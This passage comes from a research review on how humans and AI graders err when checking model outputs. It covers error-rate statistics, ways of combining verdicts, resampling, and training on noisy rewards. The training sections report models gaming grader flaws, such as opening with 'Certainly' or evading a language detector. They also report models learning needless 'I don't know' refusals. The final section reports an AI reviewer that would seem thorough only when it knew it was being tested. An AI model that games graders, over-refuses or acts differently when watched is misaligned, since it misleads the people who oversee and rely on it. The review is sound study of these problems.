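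Recchia and colleagues therefore used open consultancy, in which advisers give their own answers. They report that Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker language models as judges, also found open consultancy hard to beat reliably. Consultancy with assigned answers is still useful for measuring how well judges resist persuasion, because it supplies as many wrong answers as right ones. Longer debates between models trained to debate may still help, since neither Jain's nor Recchia's experiments tested them.

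### Whether AI graders make the same mistakes as people

If assistance makes people repeat a model's errors, another option is to get a separate verdict from an AI grader, a language model that judges another model's output. The grader's usefulness depends on which errors it makes and whether people make them too.

Whether false acceptance or false rejection is more common depends on the task. On the simpler household tasks in Shi and colleagues' collection, unassisted people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet also refused safe tasks less often, so it was more likely than people to accept a task. On the insider-trading reports, Sonnet was more likely than people to reject. People correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while the reverse happened with only 2. But Sonnet caught 4 deceptive reports that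 people missed.

Similar swings occur in technical work. CriticGPT's invented bugs could cause false rejections, and in *Beyond Accuracy* the most susceptible language model rejected most of the correct answers it checked. Developers therefore need to measure an AI grader's bias on the task in question rather than assume it will offset the bias of human checkers.

Two checkers with the same accuracy and the same leaning can still help each other if they fail on different items. Shi's team measured the overlap in failures with φ, the correlation between whether one checker is right and whether the other is. It is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between groups of people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

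If two checkers are each wrong on a share e of the items, the share on which both are wrong is

e² + φ × e × (1 − e)

Human groups and models were each wrong on roughly 35% of these items. With that error rate, the formula gives the following results.

| Pair of checkers | φ | Both wrong | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| People and a model | 0.41 | 22% | 78% |
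| Two models | 0.60 | 26% | 74% |
| Identical mistakes | 1 | 35% | 65% |

On these figures, people correct about 38% of a model's errors, and a second model corrects about 26%. People were less accurate than Gemini on the whole collection, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. A second model may therefore be a poor substitute for human checkers even when it scores higher than they do.

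These correlations come from only two models, which may share much of their training data. Shi's team also left out datasets on which a trial model scored 70% or more. This left room for people to correct errors, and they would probably have less to add on tasks where models rarely fail.

### Combining human and AI verdicts

When a person and a model disagree, someone has to decide which verdict to use. Shi and colleagues calculated the best possible result by imagining an oracle that always picks the right verdict if either is right. Its accuracy is the model's accuracy plus the share of items on which only the people are right:

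65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

No real method can be expected to reach this ceiling, because the oracle requires knowing the correct answer. The ceiling also depends on how people reached their verdicts. When people had Sonnet's three possible answers, they corrected fewer of its errors, which lowered the ceiling to about 72%. Assistance can therefore reduce what people add to a combined system even when their own accuracy stays level.

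Shi's team tried to approach the ceiling with rules for choosing between the two verdicts. Some rules picked the more confident source, and others used the human verdict when the model's confidence fell below a cut-off. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human verdict, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source. The rules fell short because confidence was a weak signal of correctness. When Sonnet got one item right and another wrong, it reported more confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human raters agreed more on the item they got right 64% of the time.

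Jain and colleagues applied a similar rule to DeepMind's fact-checking task, using human verdicts for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest and the AI's verdicts for the rest. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7% and the majority verdict of unassisted people on 80.6%, but on those 280 sentences people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Combining the verdicts raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people had search results and quotations.

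The second gain may be partly due to practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look slightly better than it is. But in the later round, the combination with unassisted people still scored 90.3%.

According to Recchia's team, a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination usually did best when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Jain's rule created that situation by giving people only the sentences on which the AI was weak.

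Such a rule can't catch errors that the AI makes confidently, because no person sees them. For 39 unsafe household tasks that people had judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. The fact-checking figures imply that the best combination still got about 167 sentences wrong, including about 125 that the rule never sent to a person.

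## Which of the two errors matters more?

Warnings, lessons and AI assistance often reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, so whether they help depends on which error does more harm overall. That depends on how many solutions are correct, how much harm each mistake does and what happens after the verdict. When a model is usually right, false rejections soon outnumber false acceptances. But false acceptances tend to do more damage when a wrong answer is dangerous, or when someone keeps asking the model until an answer passes.

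### What a verdict is worth at different base rates

Let α be the false acceptance rate, β the false rejection rate and p the base rate. Of all the solutions, a share (1 − p)α are wrong but accepted, and a share p(1 − β) are right and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + p(1 − β)]

By the same reasoning, the share of rejections that are mistaken is pβ / [pβ + (1 − p)(1 − α)]. The table shows the results for a checker who judges 1,000 solutions, accepting 40% of the wrong ones and rejecting 10% of the right ones.

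| Base rate | Wrong accepted | Right accepted | Wrong rejected | Right rejected | Accepted solutions that are wrong | Rejections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 450 | 300 | 50 | 31% | 14% |
| 90% | 40 | 810 | 60 | 90 | 4.7% | 60% |
| 99% | 4 | 891 | 6 | 99 | 0.45% | 94% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows. At a base rate of 99%, an accepted solution is almost certainly right, mostly because only 1% of the model's solutions were wrong before anyone checked them. Rejections are nearly worthless on their own, because only about one in 17 rejected solutions is actually wrong. People may therefore stop following them up.

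Automated checkers have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for made-up references in papers. If 2% of references are made up, even the best tool is right in only about 16% of its warnings.

### When accepting everything is more accurate

Someone who accepts every solution is right on a share p of them. A checker improves on this by catching errors, which adds (1 − p)(1 − α), but loses pβ by rejecting right solutions. The checker's verdicts are more accurate than pure deference only if

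(1 − p)(1 − α) > pβ

Checking each solution gives more correct verdicts than approving them all when p, the share of solutions that are right, is below (1 − α) / (1 − α + β), where α is the share of wrong solutions accepted and β is the share of right ones rejected. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students accepted 7.9% of wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of right ones, so their break-even point is about 81%. GPT-5.1 got 76% of the mechanics questions right. At that rate, the students' verdicts would be right 82% of the time, so checking would be better than approving everything. With a model that is right 90% of the time, their verdicts would be right only 80% of the time, and a student who approved everything unread would score higher.

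The break-even points for other groups follow from the error rates given in earlier sections.

| Checkers | False acceptance | False rejection | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging programs (*FindTheFlaws*) | 2.2% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Clinicians judging hard medical answers (*FindTheFlaws*) | 55.6% | 8.1% | 85% |
| Engineering students (Deutsch and Oca) | 7.9% | 21.1% | 81% |
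| Programmers judging assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) | 51.0% | 26.1% | 65% |
| School students (Puppart and Aru) | 52.1% | 28.5% | 63% |
| High-school graduates, answer only (Palod and colleagues) | 53% | 39% | 55% |

The clinicians accepted more than half of the flawed answers, but their break-even point is higher than the engineering students' because they rejected few correct ones. When 90% of answers are correct, one extra percentage point of false rejections lowers accuracy as much as nine extra points of false acceptances.

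These figures assume that people's error rates don't depend on how common wrong solutions are. If the prevalence effect applies here, checkers will reject fewer right solutions when wrong ones are rare, and their accuracy will be higher than these figures indicate.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy gives both errors equal weight, though people rarely would. Suppose checkers with the engineering students' error rates judge 1,000 calculations, of which 950 are correct. They would accept 4 of the 50 incorrect ones and reject 200 of the correct ones, making 204 mistakes. Accepting every calculation would be more accurate, with only 50 mistakes, but would catch none of the incorrect ones.

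Now suppose that every rejected calculation gets a second look, which costs $10 and is always right, and that each wrong calculation that is accepted costs $1,000. Accepting everything would cost $50,000. With checkers, the total is about $6,400, made up of about $4,000 for the wrong calculations they accept and $2,500 for second looks at the 246 they reject. The checkers make four times as many mistakes as accepting everything would, but they reduce the cost by 87%.

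If a wrong calculation did only $30 of damage, accepting everything would cost $1,500 and checking about $2,600. The two policies cost the same when a wrong calculation does about $54 of damage. Counting the time spent on the first check would raise that figure, since someone has to read all 1,000 calculations.

False rejections can also be harmful. If a doctor dismisses a model's correct warning that two drugs interact, the patient may be harmed as much as by a wrong prescription. The harm from either error depends on what people do after accepting or rejecting an answer.

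Costs also determine how much doubt a checker should need before rejecting a solution. If accepting a wrong solution is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is

c = ln[p / ((1 − p)k)] / d'

With k = 1, this is the formula given earlier for making as few mistakes as possible. The table applies it to a checker with a sensitivity (d') of 2 and a model that is right 99% of the time.

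| How bad a false acceptance is | Best threshold (c) | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as a false rejection | +2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 10 times as bad | +1.1 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 100 times as bad | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 times as bad | −1.2 | 1.6% | 56% |

How many incorrect solutions a person should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the same person should accept nearly all of them in one job and almost none in another. A study that finds people too trusting or too suspicious therefore relies, at least implicitly, on a judgment about that harm. Reducing both error rates at once requires greater sensitivity, which could come from a better test or more knowledge of the subject.

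### Asking again until an answer passes

A user who rejects an answer can ask for another. Developers automate this by having a model write solutions until one passes a set of tests or an AI grader accepts it. A false rejection then only leads to more attempts, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer.

Each attempt has three possible outcomes. The checker accepts a right solution with probability p(1 − β), accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − p)α, or rejects the solution and starts again. Since every new attempt has the same odds, the chance that the solution finally accepted is right can't exceed

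p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

The results below are for a model that is right 30% of the time and a checker with α = 20% and β = 10%.

| Attempts allowed | Right solution accepted | Wrong solution accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 59% |
| 2 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Unlimited | 66% | 34% | 0% |

Halving the false acceptance rate would raise the ceiling from 66% to 79%, while eliminating false rejections would raise it only to 68%. If the checker never accepts a wrong solution, as with a sound proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, the ceiling is 100% as long as it accepts some right solutions.

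The same limit applies to a person who keeps asking a model until an answer convinces them. If the model is right half the time, that person would end up with a right answer 58% of the time with the error rates of Puppart and Aru's school students, and 91% of the time with those of Deutsch and Oca's students.

In practice, problems vary in difficulty, so a solution accepted on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modelled this using measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on short programming tasks. The model was right 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the rest. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, a program that passes is right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42%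 on the third. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and most programs that pass on hard tasks are wrong.

In this example, stopping after two attempts is best if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. In an experiment with four models, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best when a wrong program did four times as much harm. In their theoretical model, when a wrong program did ten times as much harm, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every language model. They also found that some weak models could not match one attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

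A strict checker can't increase the number of right solutions when there is only one attempt at each problem. In Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), an AI agent's patches solved 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes, when it submitted all of them, but 25.1% when an AI grader first removed those it rated as doubtful. This score gives no credit for withholding a bad patch, so we can't tell from it whether the filter was worthwhile. The filter did raise the share of problems solved when there were more attempts to choose from. The best policy was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

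The term "false positive" can mislead because studies use it for different rates. Stroebl's team found that weaker models produced more false positives, while Iyengar found that stronger models did. The findings are compatible because Stroebl's team measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Iyengar's rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of their wrong programs pass the tests. A checker's false acceptance rate therefore depends partly on the model whose work it checks.

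### Random and systematic errors in training

In a common method of training on a checker's verdicts, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If an accepted solution earns 1 point and a rejected one nothing, right solutions earn 1 − β on average and wrong ones earn α. The difference is

(1 − β) − α = 1 − α − β

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically in *Rate or Fate?* that, when errors are random, the sign of this difference determines the direction of training. If it is positive, right solutions become more common; if zero, the model drifts; and if negative, wrong solutions take over. A smaller positive value mainly slows training. With α = 40% and β = 10%, the difference is 0.5, and training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. When they trained a small model on Python problems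 with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

The difference is 0.71 for Deutsch and Oca's students, 0.19 for Puppart and Aru's, and 0.08 for the high-school graduates who saw only answers. Training on even the last group's verdicts would improve the model, though very slowly, if the group's mistakes were random.

Noise can also reduce the final result, because training time is limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts slower learning. The two kinds of error also have different effects when 1 − α − β is the same. In the experiment by Rad's team, where this value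 was 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

A model can exploit systematic errors but not random ones, because a systematic error depends on some feature of the solution, such as a word or a format, that the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of decimal numbers and a grader that made errors of their choosing:

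| Grader's error | What the model learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | to open with "Certainly" | stopped improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | to write code-like text with an invented result | fell almost to zero |
| Rejects right answers in English | to answer in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | improved after a delay |

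At first, few solutions contained "python", so the grader's false acceptance rate was low. But every wrong solution with the word earned full reward, so such solutions became more common and the rate rose during training. Measuring the rate only at the start would not have revealed this problem. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it accepted only those on one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse.

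Using a perfect grader at every tenth training step largely fixed the cases where the model had only stopped improving, but preventing the collapse required a perfect grader at every second step.

AI graders have weaknesses of this kind even when nobody builds them in. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which 94% of a model's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:", an opening that its AI grader tended to approve. Graders that compare final answers by fixed rules more often make the opposite error and reject right answers. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an AI grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

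Some systematic errors do not get worse with training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that passed some incorrect programs in ordinary use. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and accuracy on new problems did not suffer noticeably. But nearly half of the mistaken rewards went to programs with real bugs. Most of these were on tasks where the researchers could have predicted the problem by inspecting the tests, a pattern that an average over all tasks would hide.

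### What a model can inherit from wrongful rejections

False rejections look like the milder error in most of this research, but *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, November 2026) describes a case in which they did more lasting damage. In 814 training runs, small language models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a rejected answer.

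An AI grader at its usual setting accepted many wrong answers, so the models learned to answer almost everything. Making the grader stricter fixed this, but it then rejected some correct answers. One strict grader accepted only answers with an estimated probability of being correct above 98%. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because its estimate for that answer was 96%.

The training set of 750 questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The strict grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions outside the training set, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named about 95% of the capitals it had refused to give, so it had not forgotten them.

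To confirm the cause, they changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. With a grader that was about as lenient overall as an answer key, the model refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

False acceptances spread much less. When a grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The model can infer little about other cities from a wrong answer about one city, whereas it can infer a rule from the rejection of several former capitals and apply it to the rest.

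This seems to contradict Egashira's experiments, in which false acceptances did the most harm. The results probably differ because errors spread when they depend on a feature that new problems share, such as a word in the solution or a type of question. The models in Egashira's experiment could also avoid false rejections by answering in another language. Yue and Vance's models had no accepted way to name a former capital, so answering "I don't know" earned them more reward.

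The loss was also hard to notice, because overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" were about the same as after training with equally frequent random rejections. A majority vote of five AI graders did not help, because the graders rejected mostly the same answers, ten or eleven of the twelve.

The study covers only AI graders, small models and short factual questions, so it doesn't show that human checkers' false rejections would have the same effect. But people's false rejections can also cluster, for example if checkers distrust an unfamiliar method. Developers who train on human verdicts could look for clusters by measuring false rejections separately for each kind of problem.

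### Designing checks around both errors

A useful report on a checker gives both error rates and the base rate as well as accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers. But it separated right answers from wrong ones so poorly that using its verdicts to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would require about four times as many human labels as having people judge a sample. The errors were even more lopsided in *Verification Mirage* (2026), where AI models checked their own answers to questions about medical images and the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

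A second check can reduce either error, depending on which solutions get it. The table uses the earlier example of a checker who accepts 40% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of right ones, with 1,000 solutions, 900 of them right. The second checker is assumed to have the same error rates and to make mistakes independently of the first, and the expert in the last row is assumed to be always right.

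| Policy | Extra checks | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| Second checker reviews rejections | 150 | 64 | 9 |
| Second checker reviews acceptances | 850 | 16 | 171 |
| Two checkers judge everything, expert settles disputes | 1,000, plus 210 by the expert | 16 | 9 |

Reviewing only the rejections takes little work and removes most false rejections, but it gives wrong solutions another chance to be accepted. Reviewing acceptances catches more errors but takes much more work. Only the last policy reduces both kinds of mistake, and the expert reviews just a fifth of the solutions.

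The expert never sees an error that both checkers accept, so these gains shrink when checkers tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI graders. On those problems, taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of science questions, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A second checker who uses another method, such as running a test instead of rereading the code, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

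Reviewers who can't check everything have to choose what to check first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used AI verdicts to help people correct translations of sentences into formal logic. It found that accuracy rose fastest when people first reviewed the items the AI was unsure about, then those it rejected, and finally those it accepted. This order delays the search for false acceptances, so if a wrong answer could be dangerous, reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted solutions from the start. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, points out that reviewers have nothing to sort by if a tool doesn't state its confidence.

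Organisations can measure their checkers' false acceptance rate by planting solutions with known errors among ordinary work. A hundred planted errors are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 percentage points. Without planting, if the model is right 99% of the time, a checker would have to judge about 10,000 solutions to see 100 wrong ones, and nobody would know for certain which those were. To measure false rejections, organisations need solutions that experts have confirmed are right.

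Disagreements between checkers are hard to interpret unless the actual errors are known. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, cites a comparison in which clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the reviewer may have reported some that were not there. Testing both on notes with planted errors and notes confirmed to be correct would help show which happened.

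Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In Lijo's test, an AI reviewer that knew the error rate checked either none of the figures or all of them in 96% of reviews, switching from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%. If errors were planted in a tenth of its work and it was told so, it would look thorough, although it might check nothing in everyday use. People may change more gradually, but planted errors should still be rare enough not to alter what checkers expect. They should also resemble the current model's mistakes, and organisations need to repeat the measurement when they change models.
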